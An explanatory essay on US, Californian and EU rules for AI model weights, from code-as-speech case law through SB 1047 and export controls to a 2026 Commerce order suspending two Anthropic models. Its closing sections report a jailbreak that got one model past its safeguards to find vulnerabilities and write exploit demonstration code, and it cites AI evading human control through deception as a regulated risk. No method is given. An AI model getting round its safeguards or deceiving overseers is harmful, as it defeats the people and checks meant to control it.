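Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment can cover computer code but that courts can't assume it does. Whoever claims protection must show that the use of the code that the law restricts communicates ideas. Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent gets no protection at all. To decide, a court should look at:

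- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how the people who write or use the code interact with it;
- who is communicating with whom, for instance a programmer with another person or a person with a machine;
- whether the code's purpose is to perform a function, express an idea, or both;
- what the code communicates, if anything.

Krause rejected the *Junger* judges' comparison of code to musical scores. Playing or composing music is always expressive, she wrote, but code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. If all code were speech, even a law against distributing ransomware would need a First Amendment defence. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach someone bank robbery, but that doesn't make the robbery protected speech.

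Krause did not apply the test to gun files. The company's complaint distinguished design files, which are not ready for a printer, from manufacturing files, which are. But it listed many file formats without explaining which kind each was, how people used the files or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add those facts, and it had declined. Krause therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether a design for the Liberator is speech.

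Both sides have described the ruling in their own favour. The gun-safety group Everytown, which supported New Jersey in court, republished a New York Law Journal article, *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). The title overstates the ruling, because the court left open whether the First Amendment protects some gun files. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributed the loss largely to "legal technicalities". But the court's test now binds federal trial courts in three states and requires publishers to prove that their code is expressive.

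In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision. They report that a federal judge in Florida adopted the test within two weeks and refused temporary relief in another case. They mainly object that the test has courts consider what code does too early. The judges in *Junger* considered it only when the government had to justify its restriction. Under Krause's test, a publisher can lose because of what the code does before the government has to justify anything, so New Jersey never had to show that its law prevents any shootings.

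New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. The justices asked for a response in September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By early December the court had not announced whether it would take the case.

### How a weights file differs from a gun file

Neither a gun file nor a weights file does anything by itself. Blackman and Flores argue that making a gun from a file takes additional software, a machine, materials and human judgement. A weights file needs software and a suitable computer, but many users already have both or can rent the computer, and the model then answers at once. If the model gives instructions for a weapon, someone still has to build the weapon. But a model running as an agent with access to other computers may be able to carry out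 much of a cyberattack itself, which makes it more like DeCSS than a recipe.

Model weights have a far wider range of uses than DeCSS, which unlocks DVDs, or a Liberator file, which is used to print a gun. Lawmakers could define those files by what they do, but the same weights file can translate a letter, fix a program or help someone break into a bank. Krause rejected the claim that New Jersey's law was too vague, partly because "may be used" applied only to a narrow class of digital models for making guns. A similar ban on any AI model that "may be used" to write malicious code would cover nearly every capable model, along with all its harmless uses. Lawmakers would need a different criterion, such as a score on a test of dangerous abilities.

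People can also read a gun file more easily than model weights. A designer can open one, rotate the design on screen, measure the barrel and change it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, printed the Python code for a toy model beside its weights. He wrote that anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but that even a skilled engineer can't tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with other software.

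## The 2023 "dual-use foundation model" definition and California's SB 1047

A law restricting open weights needs some way to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, tried to do this by defining a "dual-use foundation model". In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used a training-compute threshold from the order to help determine which models would be subject to safety duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's current law on advanced AI still uses the same threshold.

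### What made a model "dual-use"

The order, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set four main conditions:

- The developer trained the model on broad data, generally by self-supervision. This means that the model learned by predicting pieces of the data, so nobody had to label examples for it. Nearly all large language models start this way.
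- The model had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that later studied open models, treated 10 billion as the minimum in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).
- People could use it in a wide range of contexts. A program that only reads chest X-rays would fail this condition.
- It performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

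The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception.

Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. A model that refused every question about nerve gas still met the fourth condition if it had the dangerous knowledge.

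The words "could be easily modified" applied to closed models too, since a developer can retrain its own model. They mattered more for open models because anyone can fine-tune published weights (train them further on new data). The developer of a closed model decides which customers may fine-tune it and can screen the data they upload. A developer planning an open release had to consider every version a stranger could cheaply make, as well as the version it had tested.

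The order did not define "easily". It set no limit on the money, computing power or skill that a modification could require, and these requirements can fall as methods improve. An open model might therefore fall outside the definition when it is released but meet it a year later, when nobody could withdraw it.

### The separate reporting line

The order imposed reporting requirements on companies developing models that met the definition, but it did not limit publication. It directed the Commerce Department to require these companies to report their training plans, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests.

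Until the department wrote its own technical criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when no one can yet test the model's abilities.

The definition and the reporting line could give different answers for the same model, as three open models of the time show:

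- Meta's Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, had about 8 billion parameters. It failed the size condition, whatever it could do.
- Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, had about 47 billion. NTIA called it a dual-use foundation model. But NTIA also concluded that no current model, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet already did. A strict reading of the fourth condition might therefore have excluded Mixtral.
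- Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and easily met the size condition. Engineers estimate training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta used about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or a little over a third of the reporting line.

So the definition arguably covered the two larger models, while the interim line required a report on none of the three.

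The size condition also missed some models already being used to cause harm. NTIA noted that people were using open models with far fewer than 10 billion parameters to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. It added that better training methods let newer, smaller models match older, larger ones.

### NTIA's inquiry into open weights

The order also gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public about open weights and report to the President. NTIA, which ran the consultation, published *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that February, asking about the risks and benefits of open weights and what the government should do about them. In its instructions to NTIA, the White House had singled out the removal of safeguards as a risk and safety research as a possible benefit. NTIA received 332 comments.

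According to NTIA, supporters of restriction argued that keeping certain models from people who might misuse them would make biological weapons harder to develop. They said restriction might also stop hostile countries from building on American work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told the agency that open-source AI helps developers build and innovate. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, much as some courts had held for open-source software.

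NTIA's July 2024 report advised against restriction because the evidence was too limited to settle the question either way. The agency wanted to know the marginal risk, meaning the danger an open release adds to what people can already do with closed models, earlier open models and other tools. Most research covered models that were already public, so it provided little evidence about future ones. Restriction also had drawbacks, since outside safety researchers would lose models to study, investment might move abroad, and other countries could publish similar weights anyway.

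NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict some models if the risks grew. Closed models would give early warning, because open models tend to reach the same abilities months or years later, an interval NTIA called the "policymaking runway".

NTIA acknowledged that this plan has a serious weakness, because evidence that justifies a restriction might appear only after someone has published a dangerous model, when restricting it would achieve little. Monitoring also takes expert staff, and the agency wrote that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them.

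President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the definition and the reporting duty. It did not change the legality of publishing weights, which the order had never restricted. The research service adds that a new executive order in 2026 brought back some similar tasks but did not require a licence.

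### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, went further than the order because it could have forbidden a release. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

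The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

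Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors every year from 2026. The state's attorney general could have sued over violations, and the penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, that would have been about $10 million.

Unlike the encryption rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged, SB 1047 would not have required developers to get government approval before releasing a model. Developers would have judged the risk themselves and defended that judgement in court if the attorney general sued.

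Open models are meant to be modified, so the bill had to specify who was responsible for a modified copy. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Below either threshold, the original developer was supposed to remain responsible.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection broadly supported the bill but doubted that its rule on responsibility for modified models was workable. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance implied that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, roughly one 65-millionth of that amount, could start to change a model's behaviour. Under the bill, the original developer would still be responsible for a model even if someone else used nearly a third of the original computing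 power to change it.

The final wording on this point was muddled. Read literally, it covered a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude most of them. But developers had to test for the effects of "post-training modifications", a term that included cheap fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

### Why open developers objected, and what changed

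The shutdown duty caused the most alarm. The AI Alliance, a group launched by IBM and Meta, said in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that an early version of the bill required developers to be able to shut down a model and everything derived from it. Developers can't do this once strangers have downloaded the weights. The early text limited the duty to certain computers, but these included machines belonging to anyone who ran a large computing cluster, so the duty might have covered copies in other companies' data centres.

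Legislators fixed this by narrowing the shutdown requirement. The June amendments excluded modified copies outside the developer's control, and in the bill as passed the requirement covered only models and copies "controlled by a developer". A company that published its weights would have needed to shut down only its own copies.

The AI Alliance's complaint about exemptions was also justified. Early versions of the bill excused developers from most duties if they could show, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capability. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. The committee agreed that this made little sense and deleted the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to assess its risks.

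The standard of proof became easier to meet as well. An early draft required developers who wanted the exemption to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities. A later draft required "reasonable assurance", and the final bill required "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. Legislators also dropped a requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

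Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener on 8 August with the AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, while the bill still said "reasonable assurance". They argued that open developers can't control their users, just as the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. This comparison is weak, because a criminal can easily write a ransom note without a word processor, and the final bill covered only harms that a model caused or "materially enabled". The three organisations also objected that developers would have to find tests good enough to give assurance about modified versions. This objection was stronger, because nobody had a reliable way to predict what every possible fine-tuned copy would do.

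The amendments did not resolve the main disagreement. A closed developer could reduce the risk with filters, monitoring and account bans. An open developer would have had to show that its model was reasonably safe without any of these, even though it knew that some users would remove the model's refusals. People who feared catastrophic misuse saw this as the purpose of the bill. They thought a developer shouldn't publish a model that can help kill thousands of people once someone removes its refusals. Open developers replied that the uncertainty alone would stop them from publishing safe models.

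### Supporters, opponents and the veto

The bill's sponsors were Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. By June 2024 their supporters included the state council of a large trade union and several AI safety organisations. EFF, the digital-rights group that had backed Bernstein's lawsuit, offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi called the amended version "by far the best light-touch bill" that supporters could expect.

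Meta led the opposition among open developers. In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, the company said the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet also opposed the bill.

Developers of closed models were divided over the bill. OpenAI opposed it and wanted federal rules instead. Anthropic cautiously supported it after the August amendments. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024), the company thought the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks but found parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous".

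Some Democrats in Congress also objected. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, predicted in a letter to Wiener that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what strangers did with them (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She expected small companies to suffer most because they relied on models that larger companies gave away. She cited NTIA's week-old report as evidence that the risks did not yet justify such liability. She also noted that the bill relied on standard tests that did not exist.

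Wiener answered the concern about small companies by pointing to the cost thresholds, which would exempt most startups from the bill's duties. This did not address Lofgren's argument that a startup building on a free model from Meta would be hurt if Meta stopped publishing, even if the startup itself had no duties under the bill.

Newsom's (2024) *SB 1047 Veto Message* doesn't mention open models. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and said the state might well need its own law if Congress did nothing.

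The first objection calls for covering more models, and the second for regulating uses instead of models. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi replied that regulating uses can't work for dangerous systems because nobody can enforce the limits on users. That argument is strongest for open weights, since the provider of a closed model can enforce at least some limits on use.

### The trouble with compute thresholds

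Lawmakers like compute thresholds because they are simple. Developers know in advance whether a rule applies to them, officials can check the figure against computing records, and small developers are exempt without having to prove anything. More computing power has also tended to produce more capable models.

However, a fixed threshold can go out of date in two ways. The California committee warned that better methods might one day make a 10^25 model dangerous, and that 10^26 models might prove harmless, in which case regulators would waste time testing them while much larger models existed. Mozilla expected startups and universities to pass the threshold soon.

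SB 1047's cost test had a similar flaw. As computing gets cheaper, the price of 10^26 operations will eventually fall below $100 million. The same model would then fall outside the bill, though it would be no safer, and the state agency could not have changed the cost threshold to prevent this.

Computing thresholds suit open weights particularly poorly because they measure the original training run. Much of the danger may come from later fine-tuning, which can take a tiny fraction of the computing power. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, to reproduce some of the large model's abilities with much less computing power.

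Tests of dangerous abilities measure the risk more directly than a compute threshold does, but they have to be reliable, and a developer can't run them until it has at least a partly trained model. SB 1047 combined the two methods by using the threshold to determine which models a developer had to test and the developer's risk assessment to determine whether it could release them. This is more defensible than banning every model above the threshold, but it still misses any dangerous model below it.

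### How SB 53 and the EU AI Act treat open models

In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It kept the 10^26 threshold, dropped the cost test and put most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The law doesn't exempt open models, since publishing weights counts as deploying a model, but it doesn't forbid a release because of the risk or require a shutdown capability. An earlier draft would have made developers disclose whether they had this capability, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasted that with SB 1047's requirement to have it. An open developer can therefore comply by explaining its precautions, even if other people can later undo them.

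The European Union's AI Act has a limited open-source exemption. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The act doesn't ban developers from publishing the weights of these models, but they must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, whether it is open or closed. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is above the European threshold but was well below both American ones.

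## The 2025 export control on model weights and its exemption for published ones

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the United States added model weights to its export control list. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered only closed models. It was a small part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with advanced chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the administration wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" without helping hostile countries use AI for cyberattacks or mass surveillance.

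### What the entry controlled

Entry 4E091 covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more operations, counting those used in fine-tuning. BIS used computing power as a stand-in for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It chose 10^26 because weaker models were already stored worldwide and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected models above the threshold to make it much easier to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

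BIS controlled the weights rather than the architecture or code because the weights are the hardest part to replace. A rival can often read about an architecture or reverse-engineer it, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months.

An exporter needed a licence to send these weights to any country. A licence exception covered most recipients with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, if they stored the weights securely and outside countries such as China. BIS would normally refuse a licence for anyone else, including companies from Poland and India. The rule also applied to closed weights that a foreign laboratory had trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR.

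The new licence requirement did not cover two common activities. A laboratory headquartered in one of the listed countries could give the weights to its regular foreign employees, and customers anywhere could keep using a closed model over the internet. Commerce did not try to restrict this remote use until its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

### How open models moved the line

The entry did not control weights that a developer had "published", as section 734.7 defines the word. This exemption complicated the treatment of closed models that might be weaker than published ones, and of private models that a company might build from published weights.

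BIS saw no point in guarding a closed model if anyone could download a better one. The rule therefore exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model. The comparison used an average of common benchmarks and assumed the most efficient published training methods. As open models improved, the threshold would rise and exempt more closed models. It would not fall when training became more efficient, so exporters could rely on it. The text did not limit the comparison to American models, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by publishing a strong open model.

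A private model built from public weights was also exempt if the extra training stayed below a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, apparently by mistake.)

### One model through the rule

Suppose an American laboratory trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The rule's example counts the usual six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold.

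While the laboratory keeps the weights private, it can send them to a German company's secure data centre without a licence, but it needs one to send them to a Polish company and should expect BIS to refuse.

The laboratory then distils the model by training a small private model with 2 × 10^25 operations, mostly on unpublished text that the large model generated. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations that produced the data to the total. It also had to add the operations that trained the other model, unless that model's weights were public. The small model's total is therefore at least 1.4 × 10^26, so the entry controls it too, even though its own training was well below the threshold. Unlike most compute thresholds, this one would have covered some distilled models.

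A rival then publishes a stronger model that would take 1.6 × 10^26 operations to match, which raises the minimum to that number. The entry no longer covers the laboratory's large model, even though it hasn't changed. Nor does it cover the small model if that model's total, including the operations used to produce its training text, is under 1.6 × 10^26.

Finally, a startup downloads the rival's model, trains it with another 3 × 10^25 operations and keeps the result private. The limit is a quarter of 1.6 × 10^26, or 4 × 10^25, so the startup's model is exempt. If it had used 5 × 10^25 operations, it would have needed a licence to send the weights to Poland, unless it had published them.

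### Why BIS exempted published weights

BIS described the exemption as consistent with its general practice, since the EAR already excluded most published technology and software. It could have made an exception to that exclusion for weights, as it had for printable gun files, but gave three reasons for not doing so.

The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the control's threshold, so the exemption did not yet free any known model from the control. It also judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because open developers had used less computing power and partly because closed developers kept better methods secret.

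The third reason was that open models had benefits. Small research groups could use them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and governments could examine their risks directly. Small companies could build products that large AI developers lacked the expertise to make. BIS cited translation software, where many of the best products came from small companies using open models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and promised to keep monitoring open models, as NTIA had recommended. The first two reasons depended on how open models compared with closed ones in January 2025, so they would weaken as open models caught up. The benefits would remain, but BIS would have to weigh them against greater risks.

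### Was the exemption a loophole?

Under this rule, a laboratory that could not get a licence to send its weights to one company in Warsaw could legally publish them for anyone to download, including the Chinese military. This fits poorly with BIS's reason for refusing most licences, which was that a terrorist group with one diverted copy could gain permanent access to all the model's capabilities.

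Few companies would have published their model weights just to avoid the licence requirement. A closed developer makes money because customers can't get the weights elsewhere, and it would lose most of that advantage by publishing them to reach one foreign data centre. It could also serve foreign customers over the internet without a licence.

The more serious problem is that a developer may want to publish for its own reasons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that hostile governments and criminals can use an open model even if they lack the resources to build their own. The rule did not require developers to test a model before publishing it, or even to tell BIS. Some supporters of open models would accept more caution. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI developer Thinking Machines, calls safe open models "public goods" but favours thorough testing and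 staged releases.

One defence of the exemption is that governments can't control a file once it is public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control at that point, and argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. This loss of control is a good reason not to require licences for later copies, or for closed models weaker than the public one. It doesn't justify exempting the first upload, because until then only the developer has the file and a licence requirement could still stop the release. The defence is more persuasive for foreign models, because BIS would struggle to make a Chinese company in China apply for permission to publish.

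The better defence is BIS's judgement that the benefits were greater, but whether that is true depends on how dangerous the models are. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* discusses models capable enough to raise the risk of pandemics substantially. It estimates that releasing them openly would cause expected damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, which implies roughly 100,000 expected deaths a year. To offset this, open release would have to raise GDP by about 0.1% to 1% more than closed release of the same models would, which the author doubts.

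These figures are rough and depend on the assumption that keeping the models closed would remove most of the danger. The essay also says that open models could reduce the risk of people losing control of AI, which might change the balance. But its argument is compatible with BIS's decision, because BIS was judging the models of January 2025 and the essay is about more dangerous ones.

The Trump administration later made a similar exemption. In June 2026 the President ordered a framework for testing advanced models before release, with voluntary government reviews. The framework initially left out open models, but officials told AI companies in August that they were considering including them (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

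### The slow rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The Harvard Law Review essay quotes BIS's complaint that the rule "stifled American innovation". Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not specifically said what would happen to the control on weights.

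BIS could not repeal the regulation with a press release and needed to publish a formal notice in the Federal Register. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* pointed out that it had not done so. Entry 4E091 therefore stayed on the control list. That June, Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quoted Felice Laird, a former Commerce official, as saying, "Either fix it or don't." She said she would advise companies to comply with the rules as published.

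Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to examine the announcement. In May 2026, GAO decided that the planned rescission was not yet a final action it could review. But it held that Commerce's blanket promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in force. The firm warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case, so a company that relied on the press release could not be sure it was safe from enforcement.

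BIS planned to finish the rescission by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The entry was still on the control list in June, when Commerce used an is-informed letter to restrict Anthropic's models. BIS removed it in November, according to Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

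The older controls on advanced chips stayed in place throughout, and they cover many of the chips that developers use to train advanced models. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they still needed licences to sell such chips to companies headquartered in China, Miller & Chevalier report. In January, however, it had begun deciding licences for some of the chips case by case instead of presuming refusal.

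### Open models in the AI Action Plan

In July 2025, two months after announcing the rescission, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, lists encouraging open-source and open-weight models among the plan's main initiatives. Under the plan, developers would choose between open and closed release, but the government would create good conditions for open models, partly by helping startups and universities get computing power.

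Some of the plan's reasons resembled those BIS had given under Biden. Startups could build on open models without depending on a closed provider, and academics needed access to weights for rigorous experiments. The plan added that many businesses and government agencies have sensitive data they can't send to an outside company. This supported the broader aim stated at the start of AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which was for America to lead the world in applying AI as well as in building the most powerful systems.

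The plan also aimed to spread American open models abroad, on the grounds that open models could become global standards in business and research. It called for exporting American AI, including models, to every country willing to join an American-led alliance. BIS's 2025 rule would have set a presumption against exporting the strongest closed weights to a company from Poland, whereas the plan aimed to get countries like Poland to adopt American models before they adopted Chinese ones.

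## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, eleven months after the AI Action Plan called for exporting American models to allies, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The company shut both down worldwide. Rozenshtein notes that the government had never enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model before. Both models were closed-weight, and Commerce withdrew the order before any court ruled on it. But its legal theory has consequences for open weights, because a file of weights fits the export rules much better than a hosted service does.

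### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had set up a voluntary review of advanced models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says an earlier plan allowed 90 days, but the President dropped it after industry leaders complained that it would slow them down.

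The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing a model. Since this mentions publication, it covers open weights. But another section preserves whatever powers Congress has already given the agencies, and Commerce soon relied on one of them. R Street's reading of the provision as a ban on licensing is therefore too strong.

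The review didn't exist yet when Anthropic released the two models on 9 June, because the government had 60 days to design it. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told officials about the planned release several times and they had not objected. A person close to the company said in a Reuters report by Freifeld that the government had also helped test Fable and approved its release.

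### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable strong safeguards and sold it to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix security flaws.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called the administration. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat.

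Anthropic had not taken down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. The letter required an individual licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted by News Times (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

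Americans lost access too, although the letter did not restrict them. Lutnick seems to have wanted this. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the call that the company would not be able to keep the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

### How dangerous was the bypass?

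David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Fortune (2026), he said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw Fable. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users something like a working cyber weapon. Lutnick warned in his letter that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might obtain the models, but Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

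Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code. Moonshot publishes the weights of many of its models, so an order against Anthropic may have done little to keep this ability from anyone.

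More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

Anthropic's comparison shows that the demonstration was unremarkable, but it doesn't by itself rule out that the bypass could have unlocked something worse, which officials presumably feared. thezvi proposed testing this directly on real software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't, to see whether someone using the bypass on Fable does any better than someone using the weaker models. He expected no difference. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. It also says that Commerce's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the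 old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

There is still a reasonable case for acting first. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless calls a fast and sweeping suspension the conservative choice, because officials can stop the exports at once and settle the technical dispute afterwards. Anthropic could restore a hosted model after a false alarm, but nobody could undo a serious cyberattack. Even thezvi, who thought the alarm was baseless, wrote that Anthropic should have taken Fable down while it argued with the White House.

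How persuasive this is depends on what the government was trying to control. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes controlling a model because it has a sensitive ability from controlling it because it adds to what adversaries can already do. Officials who look only at the ability can act before it spreads too widely to be recalled, without needing to know what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so officials could restrict almost any of them.

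Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't reach Mythos's level. That argument needs evidence that the bypass gave Fable's users something they couldn't get from weaker models, and Anthropic's tests suggest that it didn't. The administration was also feuding with Anthropic, which it had put on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but retaliation is hard to rule out without published criteria.

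### Partial restoration and withdrawal

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026). The listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a licence, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

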